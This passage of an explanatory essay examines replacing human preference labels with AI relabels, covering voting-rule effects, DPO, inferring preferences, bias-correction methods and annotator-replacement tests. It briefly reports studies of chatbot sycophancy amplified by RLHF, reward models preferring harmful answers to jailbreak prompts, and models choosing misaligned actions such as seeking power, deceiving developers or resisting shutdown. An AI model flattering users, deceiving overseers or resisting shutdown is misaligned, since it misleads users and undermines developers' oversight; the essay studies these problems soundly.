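Suppose 40 percent of people prefer reply B to reply A and everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 0.7. A relabeler then replaces each person's choice with the majority's choice for that pair.

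| | A (gentle) | B (mixed) | C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, people's own labels | 0.6 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| Average win rate, majority labels | **1** | 0.5 | 0 |

The winner changes from B to A, which forty percent of people rank last. Every new label matches what most people prefer, so a developer who checked the relabeler against majority votes would find no errors.

This can happen without AI. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects already reduce votes to the majority's choice before training. Doing so replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks first the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. A judge model has the same effect if it always picks the majority's favorite. If the judge instead predicted that 60 percent of people would choose A over B, and the developer trained on those percentages, B would still win.

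### Is either winner correct?

Neither A nor B is the right answer by definition. A majority prefers A to each alternative, and many theorists think such an option should always win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the lack of this guarantee among the known faults of Borda-like training. In B's favor, nobody ranks it last. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda rewards broad acceptability, and its critics object that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

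B's victory also depends on C. If the developer had offered only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Everyone ranks C below B, so adding C gives B enough extra wins to put it first. The developer decides which replies to compare, and a model usually writes them, so a model can influence the result even when people supply every label. Majority rule has a different weakness. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no reply beats all the others.

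People can also manipulate a Borda count. If the sixty percent pretended to rank B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A judge model has no such incentive, which is an advantage, although the person who writes its instructions may favor one of the replies.

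Random error, the usual reason for relabeling, is less of a threat to the ranking than the relabeler is. Suppose people press the wrong button in a fraction δ of all comparisons. Each average win rate *w* becomes

$$w' = \delta + (1-2\delta)\,w$$

With a fifth of the labels reversed, the win rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.56, 0.62 and 0.32. The gaps shrink, but the order stays the same for any δ below one half. A developer would need nearly three times as many labels to measure the smaller gaps equally well, which is expensive, but B would still rank first. This holds only if errors are equally likely on every pair. If people misread long replies more often than short ones, for example, the order could change.

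### From a ranking to a chatbot

Training turns a ranking into behavior, and majority labels can make that behavior more extreme. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats DPO as a voting rule that outputs probabilities. If everyone ranks all the options and the starting model favors none of them, DPO puts them in the same order as a Borda count. But DPO differs from the standard probabilistic version of Borda, and it violates two rules about how the result should change when another person votes.

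Their formula gives the following result for the three replies, with the parameter that limits drift from the starting model set to 1.

| Share of the trained chatbot's answers | A (gentle) | B (mixed) | C (blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own labels | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Majority labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With majority labels, A never loses, so no amount of training fits the data perfectly. The fit keeps improving as the chatbot's use of A approaches 100 percent. A developer would normally stop training at some point, so the trained chatbot would be less extreme than the table suggests, but training would still push it in that direction.

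A fit to people's own labels is also misleading, because one score per reply can't represent two groups with different tastes. The scores behind the first row predict that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do.

### How much people care

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and each lose 1 point of benefit because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points each. Including the information adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but 80 percent of users would prefer to leave it out.

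They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If the low-income students had gained only 2 points each, the votes would have been the same, but the information would have done slightly more harm than good.

A model relabeler could do better than the votes here. Without any private information from the annotators, it can identify that the reply concerns financial aid and probably infer that such aid determines whether some students can afford college. If it gave these facts proper weight, it would choose the reply that the majority rejected, and on these numbers that would be the right choice. The same confidence would be misplaced with Marta, because the text of her question doesn't show how tired she is of condolences.

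Disagreement among labels can at least show a developer that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and they did not mark which kind each label was. They calculated that the visible text explained 63 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone and 53 percent for the harmlessness labels alone, but 41 percent for the two together.

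The warning helped on a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to 25 percent of them, compared with 13 percent when the reward model scored each response by the bottom of its range. A relabeler with a single rule would have removed the disagreement that made this improvement possible. If that rule had been clear about when safety should come before helpfulness, the method might also have been unnecessary.

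### Which choices were mistakes?

A relabeler that corrects human errors has to know which choices were errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone can't answer this. They describe a person by two parts: a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π:

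$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three of the possible explanations are absurd, but they fit any behavior perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they did.

More observation doesn't help, since all three already predict everything the person will do.

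When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any explanation that fits a person's behavior is enough to reconstruct it, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behavior itself. The three absurd explanations add almost nothing to such a description, so they are about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation has to add details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces an about equally complex explanation in which the person wants the opposite.

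To choose among the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Marta may have picked the blunt reply because she wanted plain speech, or she may have needed comfort and been too upset to recognize it. If a model reverses her choice, the new label depends on the second explanation but doesn't record that assumption. A later researcher with a better theory of grief could reconsider her original choice only if the developer had kept it.

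Keeping her label also involves an assumption. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, so if grief led most people to make the same choice against their own interests, a reward model would learn that mistake as a value. Relabeling therefore replaces one normative assumption with another, and the new one may be better.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests it would be better to assume, in general, that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. This assumption would rule out the absurd explanations and give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely hard to carry out.

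Everyday life also suggests that the problem is manageable in many cases. People judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Almost everyone assumes, for example, that a person who names a dog's breed wants to name the right one. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have learned many of these assumptions, which would explain why correcting "beagle" to "basset hound" seems so safe.

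People agree less about whether a grieving person should want comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann review evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even in the same person after hearing an argument. They conclude that any particular way of dividing behavior into wants and mistakes would "provide additional information about the cultural background of the decomposer". When a model makes this division for millions of labels, the whole dataset reflects that model's background.

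### The case against learning from raw preferences

All of this counts against relabeling only if people's raw choices are worth learning from. Several researchers doubt that they are, or at least that they should be the target of learning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty and kindness, which they weigh differently in different situations and sometimes can't weigh against each other at all. A preference label records the outcome and leaves out the values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that a preference omits the moral reasoning that led to it. The evidence on non-attitudes suggests that some labels may not even reflect a stable view.

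Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators in RLHF usually apply a standard, such as which reply is more helpful or less harmful, rather than report what they want for themselves. This considerably strengthens the case for AI labels. If the task is to apply a standard, a model given a clear statement of it might do as well as a hired worker, and replacing the worker's label discards no information about personal wishes.

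Counting such judgments equally can also produce bad results. If most annotators don't notice a demeaning stereotype, a reward model will learn that it is harmless. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should reproduce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which everyone affected should help negotiate. They count Constitutional AI among the methods that already move in this direction.

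Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that preferences can be coherent and sincere and still lead societies into corruption, polarization or collapse. They want developers to train AI for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer, and to allow differences of value only within those limits. They object to relying on negotiation, because people who reject honesty or the rule of law could negotiate those standards away.

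Their best evidence is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data which found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. People say they want honest answers, but they partly reward agreement when they label. A developer who replaced their labels with those of a judge told to ignore flattery might come closer to what the annotators say they value.

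Another advantage of written principles is that anyone can read them, object to a particular sentence, and propose a better one. Nobody can do that with a large set of human comparisons, whose combined effect depends on who the annotators were and on a voting rule that few developers knew they were using.

### Can developers teach values without human labels?

An experiment with synthetic documents suggests that developers can instill at least some dispositions directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well, for instance by accepting a shutdown or refusing to deceive their developers. These documents, which other models had written as news stories, research papers,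 science fiction and so on, made up about 1 percent of the training data.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power or hiding information. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

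| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after all the models had gone through the same instruction and preference training. When given a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only near the end of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

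These results are limited because the models were far smaller than the leading ones, the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The training documents and test questions also came from the same research program, but the models did well on scenarios without matching documents, which suggests that they learned more than a set of answers.

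Still, this is strong evidence that some parts of value learning don't need human labels. Most people would agree that an AI system should not deceive its developers or resist a shutdown, and a developer can write that down without asking Marta. A model could learn to care about what a grieving person wants from a million well-written stories about considerate chatbots, but it could not learn from them whether Marta wants comfort.

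Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that a good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's preferences and still has to learn them for each user. They describe the preferences that developers collect as "simply *information* as to what we truly care about". If so, relabeling destroys evidence even when preferences are the wrong target. It also tends to remove the evidence they consider most valuable, which is evidence about people's reasons. We can learn more about Marta's reasons from her caption than from her click.

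Kazeev and Phan's proposal also depends on such evidence. They would judge advice by its results instead of users' approval, but they say the user's goal determines which results count. A system can't apply that test to Marta's question until it knows whether she wants to feel better tonight or to know what the coming months will be like.

### Who supplies the principles?

Replacing human labels with written principles shifts disagreement from the labels to the principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that a list of principles itself comes from combining people's views, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict. Tice and colleagues chose the dispositions in their documents themselves, and they describe which values AI systems should have as an important open problem outside the scope of their work.

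Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards. This is fairer than leaving the choice to a company, but it takes much longer than buying labels, and the participants would still need to know how a principle affects people unlike themselves. The sixty percent who like the gentle reply might agree to "be compassionate" without realizing that the other forty percent find that reply the least compassionate of the three. They could learn this from people's original choices, but not from labels that record only what the majority chose.

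A principle also needs interpretation. Anyone can read "be compassionate", but it doesn't settle whether to comfort Marta or answer her plainly. The judge model decides that for each pair, using unwritten tendencies from its own training. Inspecting the principles is therefore a good way to check what a developer intended, but finding out what the labels reward requires examining the judge's choices. Measurements show that these can differ from people's choices.

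### What optimization does to a small bias

Even a slight lean in the labels can have a large effect on the finished chatbot. In the idealized form of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\kappa r(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the score, and κ is the optimization strength, meaning how far the developer lets the model move from π₀.

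Suppose people are evenly divided between the gentle reply and the blunt one, but a judge model chooses the gentle one 55 percent of the time. The gap between the two scores is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model used both replies equally often, the trained model would use them as follows.

| Strength κ | Gentle replies, people's own labels | Gentle replies, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
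| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 73% |
| 10 | 50% | 88% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% |

A developer who compared the judge with people would see a difference of 5 percentage points and might reasonably ignore it. At the highest strength in the table, the chatbot would almost never give the reply half its users want.

Human bias grows in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when annotators favor agreement on average, the learned reward does too, and further training amplifies that bias. If people chose flattering replies 55 percent of the time, the right-hand column would apply to flattery. The calculation shows that a shared bias matters much more than random error, whoever produced the labels, so it gives no general reason to prefer human labels.

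A developer who knows about a lean can correct it, for example by telling the judge to ignore flattery. To find an unknown lean, the developer needs something to compare the judge with. In the table, a developer can tell that the judge's 55 percent should have been 50 only by checking the people's labels, and could not do so after overwriting them.

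## Can the human signal be kept while the errors are removed?

A developer who keeps even a few human labels can use them to correct a model's labels, to choose which items a person still needs to label, or to test whether the model should be labeling at all. These methods can remove a lot of error, but they can't recover information that nobody recorded.

### Subtracting the model's bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer gentle replies to blunt ones. A judge model compares 10,000 pairs and picks the gentle reply in 70 percent of them. For another 100 random pairs from the same source, the developer has labels from both the model and people. The model picks the gentle reply in 68 percent of these pairs, and people pick it in 58 percent. The model seems to favor gentle replies by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is

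$$70\% - (68\% - 58\%) = 60\%$$

Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference, though *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* traces the idea to survey statisticians of the 1970s. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general formula for training a model, which for a simple average becomes

$$\text{estimate} = h_n + \lambda\,(m_N - m_n)$$

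Here *h_n* is the human average on the pairs with both labels, *m_n* is the model's average on the same pairs, and *m_N* is its average on the large set. Setting λ to 1 gives 58 + (70 − 68) = 60, and setting it to 0 ignores the model and gives 58. The model's two averages differ only by chance, so no fixed value of λ biases the estimate, but some values make it much noisier.

This corrects the average but leaves the individual labels unchanged. Of the 10,000 labels, about 1,000 too many favor the gentle reply, but the calculation can't identify which ones. If the model got Marta's preference wrong, her label stays wrong, and the correction doesn't reveal why she wanted the blunt reply.

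### How much are the AI labels worth?

The correction is estimated from only 100 pairs, which limits its precision. Suppose the judge and people agree on 70 percent of pairs, about the rate Wedgwood and colleagues found. The corrected estimate then has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of 5.4 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 49 to 71 percent. An estimate from the 100 human labels alone has a standard error of 4.9 points, so in this case ignoring the model gives a more precise estimate than subtracting its bias.

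Choosing the best λ avoids this. The last column below shows how many extra human labels would improve the estimate as much as the 10,000 AI labels do.

| Agreement between judge and people | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent extra human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 points | 2.9 points | 180 |
| 80% | 4.4 points | 4.0 points | 52 |
| 70% | 5.4 points | 4.6 points | 16 |

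At 70 percent agreement, the 10,000 AI labels are worth about 16 human labels, which might well cost less. A million AI labels would be worth no more. Frankel and colleagues prove that unbiased corrections of this kind have a minimum error that only more human labels can reduce, unless the AI and human labels are perfectly correlated.

The same problem appears in real data. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three models label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They used the labels to estimate differences between groups, such as how much more hate speech one platform had than another, and corrected the estimates with a few hundred human labels. For hate speech, human labels alone gave a typical error of 5.23 points, while subtracting the bias of each model's single best label gave errors of 5.67 to 6.25 points. For protests, this correction was also slightly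 worse than using the human labels alone for all three models.

Keeping the probability the model gave to each category, instead of only its top choice, reduced the error of the simple correction by 3 to 21 percent. Learning from the human labels how much to rely on the model also helped. With both changes, the estimates were more accurate than those from human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

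The probabilities also preserve some human disagreement. Five people had labeled each news sentence, and when a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence being factual, a larger share of the five usually agreed. A judge that reports a 60 percent preference for gentle replies therefore gives a developer more information than one that reports only "gentle", but it doesn't identify the people in the other 40 percent.

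For the protest reports, using the AI labels without correction gave the smallest errors. The models' bias there was evidently small, so correcting it with a few hundred human labels added more error from noise than it removed.

### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align deals with this problem by correcting only part of the bias when human labels are scarce. If *B* is the model's bias and *F* is the lowest standard error an unbiased correction can reach, the best fraction of the bias to remove is

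$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + F^2}$$

In the example with 70 percent agreement, *F* is 4.6 points. If the bias is 10 points, the developer should remove 83 percent of it, which lowers the typical error to 4.2 points. With a bias of 3 points and the same *F*, the developer should remove 30 percent, and the typical error would be 2.5 points.

But the developer doesn't know *B*. The estimate from 100 pairs has a standard error of more than 5 points, so it is hard to tell a bias of 3 from one of 10. Frankel and colleagues instead adjust the correction throughout training, using new batches of data. Any bias that remains is still a systematic difference between the model and people, which the human labels were supposed to reveal.

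Researchers tested ABC-Align by training a reward model with human labels for 5 percent of the data and labels from another model, the teacher, for the rest. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs not used in training.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Best λ during training | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 70% | 73% |
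| 50% (chance) | 66% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, including the bottom one, where the teacher agreed with people only half the time. Such a teacher provides no useful information about which reply people prefer, yet ABC-Align still gained 5 points over human labels alone. That gain must have another cause, perhaps steadier training, which could also explain some of the improvement in the other rows.

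*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the subtraction to chatbot training. Its simpler method measures how much the training loss changes when AI labels replace trusted ones on the same pairs, then subtracts that difference from the loss on the large AI-labeled set. It also reweights the pairs with trusted labels if their responses came from a different source.

The researchers gave each judge a known bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, and supplied trusted labels for 20 percent of the data. For summaries, the win rate against reference summaries was 71.8 percent when they mixed the judge's labels with the trusted ones, 74.6 percent with the correction, and 81.6 percent with trusted labels throughout. Across the three tasks, the correction closed between 29 and 55 percent of the gap between plain mixing and fully trusted labels. Their other method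 was less reliable. When the share of trusted labels rose from 20 to 30 percent, its win rate according to an independent judge fell from 67.0 to 63.5 percent, below that of plain mixing.

None of the trusted labels in that study came directly from people. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model labeled the film reviews. Frankel and colleagues likewise ran their largest preference experiment on UltraFeedback, whose supposedly human labels came from GPT-4. The mathematics would also apply to people's labels, but the gains could be smaller because people's choices depend partly on context missing from the text and are therefore harder to predict from it.

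### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A developer can also reserve human labeling for the items a model is most likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with GPT-4o's labels for every pair, train a reward model on them, and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. Labels near the top fit the general pattern. Labels at the very bottom contradict it so strongly that the method reverses them automatically. People label a batch of the pairs just above those.

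The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, along with the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6 percent of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent. On summaries, human labels for 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. Chatbots trained on the final labels also did better than chatbots trained on full human annotation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, their win rates against a common starting model were 58.1 percent versus 55.7 on HH-RLHF and 62.3 versus 60.2 on summaries.

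However, the "full human annotation" included labels that a model had changed. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, 25 percent of them in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the summary data. They used the altered labels as the correct answers in every experiment and as the "human" labels that the method requested. They justify this by saying that annotators make many mistakes and that chatbots trained on the altered labels won more often, but the same judge model picked those winners too.

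Reversing the labels that a reward model can't explain considerably weakens the claim, because it removes unusual choices along with careless ones and leaves labels that are easier for another reward model to learn. If the final labels were equally accurate on reversed and unreversed pairs, they would match the original choices of HH-RLHF's annotators only about 70 percent of the time (0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25). The experiment shows that targeted labeling can reproduce a cleaned-up standard with 6 percent of the human labels, but it doesn't show that those labels preserve what the other 94 percent contained.

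The way RLTHF selects pairs for review can also miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o chose the gentle reply to every question like Marta's, the reward model would learn that pattern confidently and those pairs would rank near the top, where people check only a few labels. Those checks cover less than 0.1 percent of the data, which is enough to catch a serious misunderstanding of the task but not a mistake about one kind of user.

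For text classification, Nakamura and colleagues propose a different signal for choosing which texts people review, namely disagreement among several models. People would first clarify the written rules by applying them to a small random sample, then use the models' disagreements to find more borderline cases. For texts that remain ambiguous, they would report a range of possible results instead of assuming each text has one right label. This suits tasks where the ambiguity is in the text or the rules. But models also make many of the same mistakes, and their disagreements wouldn't flag a text that they all mislabel in the same way.

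The remedy is to choose part of the human sample at random. Wang and Li use a formula that allows some items to have a higher chance of selection than others:

$$\text{corrected label} = \text{model's label} + \frac{\text{human label} - \text{model's label}}{\text{chance of selection}}$$

The second term applies only to items that people labeled. If an item had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, its correction counts ten times because it represents ten similar items. A developer can therefore oversample cases the model is unsure about and still estimate the overall bias correctly, as long as every item had some chance of selection. If the cases the model was confident about had no chance of selection, reweighting can't reveal the mistakes among them.

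### Testing whether a model may replace people

Before replacing annotators, a developer can check whether the model represents the group as well as its members do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for this that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, on each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

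"Well enough" includes a discount for the model's lower cost. The recommended discount is 20 percentage points for expert annotators, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowdworkers. If an expert matches or beats the model on 90 percent of items, and the model matches or beats the expert on 75 percent, the model can still pass because 75 is more than 90 minus 20. There must also be enough items to rule out chance.

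Whether a model passes depends largely on the size of the discount. Calderon and colleagues tested four models at different discounts. Nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when the discount was above 30 points, but all of them failed on every dataset but one when it was below 5 points.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with the recommended discounts. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts chose between two chatbot conversations. It is also the dataset most like the preference labels that developers want to replace. Current models might do better on it. Results also varied within datasets. When models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all of them did well on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten criteria. The criteria that models had trouble with often required more emotional intelligence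 or a better grasp of context.

The test's result depends heavily on which annotators take part. In simulations, models passed more easily when the annotators were unreliable, so a researcher could get a model to pass by hiring careless ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to use a small discount when agreement is low.

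The test can also hide a loss when the annotators are careful. Suppose three people judge the replies to Marta's question, and two of them choose the gentle one, as does the model. When the test leaves out the person who chose the blunt reply, the model agrees with both remaining people and that person agrees with neither. When it leaves out one of the others, the model and the person left out tie, because each agrees with one of the two who remain. The model therefore gets the best possible result on this item, even though its label doesn't reflect the choice of a third of the group.

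Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the design of their test guarantees a perfect score to a model that always gives the majority's answer. For subjective tasks, they suggest a modified version that gives more weight to minority opinions.

Another variant compares the model with ordinary annotators by how well each matches a single expert. A developer could treat the writer of a post as the expert on what the writer felt. The models in Li and colleagues' study might well have passed this test, even though they missed about half of the emotions the writers reported. Passing can justify replacing the annotators but not the writer's own label.

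### Recording more in the first place

All of these methods work with existing labels. If the dataset never included Marta's reason, no correction, selection rule or test can supply it. A developer who is still collecting data can record more.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own label | What the writer felt or meant | Only the author can supply it |
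| Who gave each label | Whether the same people keep disagreeing | It makes people easier to trace |
| A stated reason | Whether people understood the question the same way | It takes longer than a click, and people can invent reasons |
| A second judgment later | Whether the first was a slip | People may sincerely change their minds |
| The original beside the relabel | What the relabeler changed | It may contain private details |

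The evidence is strongest for author labels, because comparisons with authors' own answers showed how much other people and models had missed. These labels work best when the author is already present, as Marta is when she chooses between two replies. The developer could ask her one optional question, such as whether she wanted comfort or information. Finding the people who wrote old web pages is usually impractical.

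An annotator's stated reasons can change how people interpret a label, as they did for the tweet that thanked a writer for being "so entertaining". Recording who gave each label lets researchers learn each annotator's patterns, and repeating a few items costs little. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from datasets that researchers built to study disagreement, so their effect on a finished chatbot is less certain.

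Keeping the original data is by far the cheapest option because it takes little storage. A preference label is one bit, so the original choices for 40 million pairs would fit in 5 megabytes. Alt-text for 100 million images would take 8 gigabytes at about 80 characters each. Alt-text is also useful for training, both mixed with model captions and as input to a captioner. Developers can use the original choices to measure a new judge model's bias without paying for new labels, provided people made those choices under the same instructions as the judge.

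### The cost in privacy

The details that make human data informative can also identify people. Removing names may not be enough, because people's labeling habits and writing can still identify them. Chen and colleagues' classifier told four annotators apart, though picking one person out of thousands would be much harder. The reasons people give may also reveal facts about someone who never agreed to take part, such as Marta's father or brother.

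Relabeling has a privacy advantage, because a caption that describes only a basset hound by a door can't teach a model that Marta's father has died. If she later deletes her post, a developer who kept the original should probably delete it too.

Developers can reduce this conflict by separating the data they train on from the data they use to check the relabeler. They could train an image generator on the relabeled captions and keep the originals for a limited time, with access restricted to a few people, to measure what the relabeler changes. That protects Marta better than publishing everything, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

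For preference labels, a short reason may be enough. If Marta agreed, the developer could store "recently bereaved, tired of condolences" beside her choice and delete the rest of the conversation.
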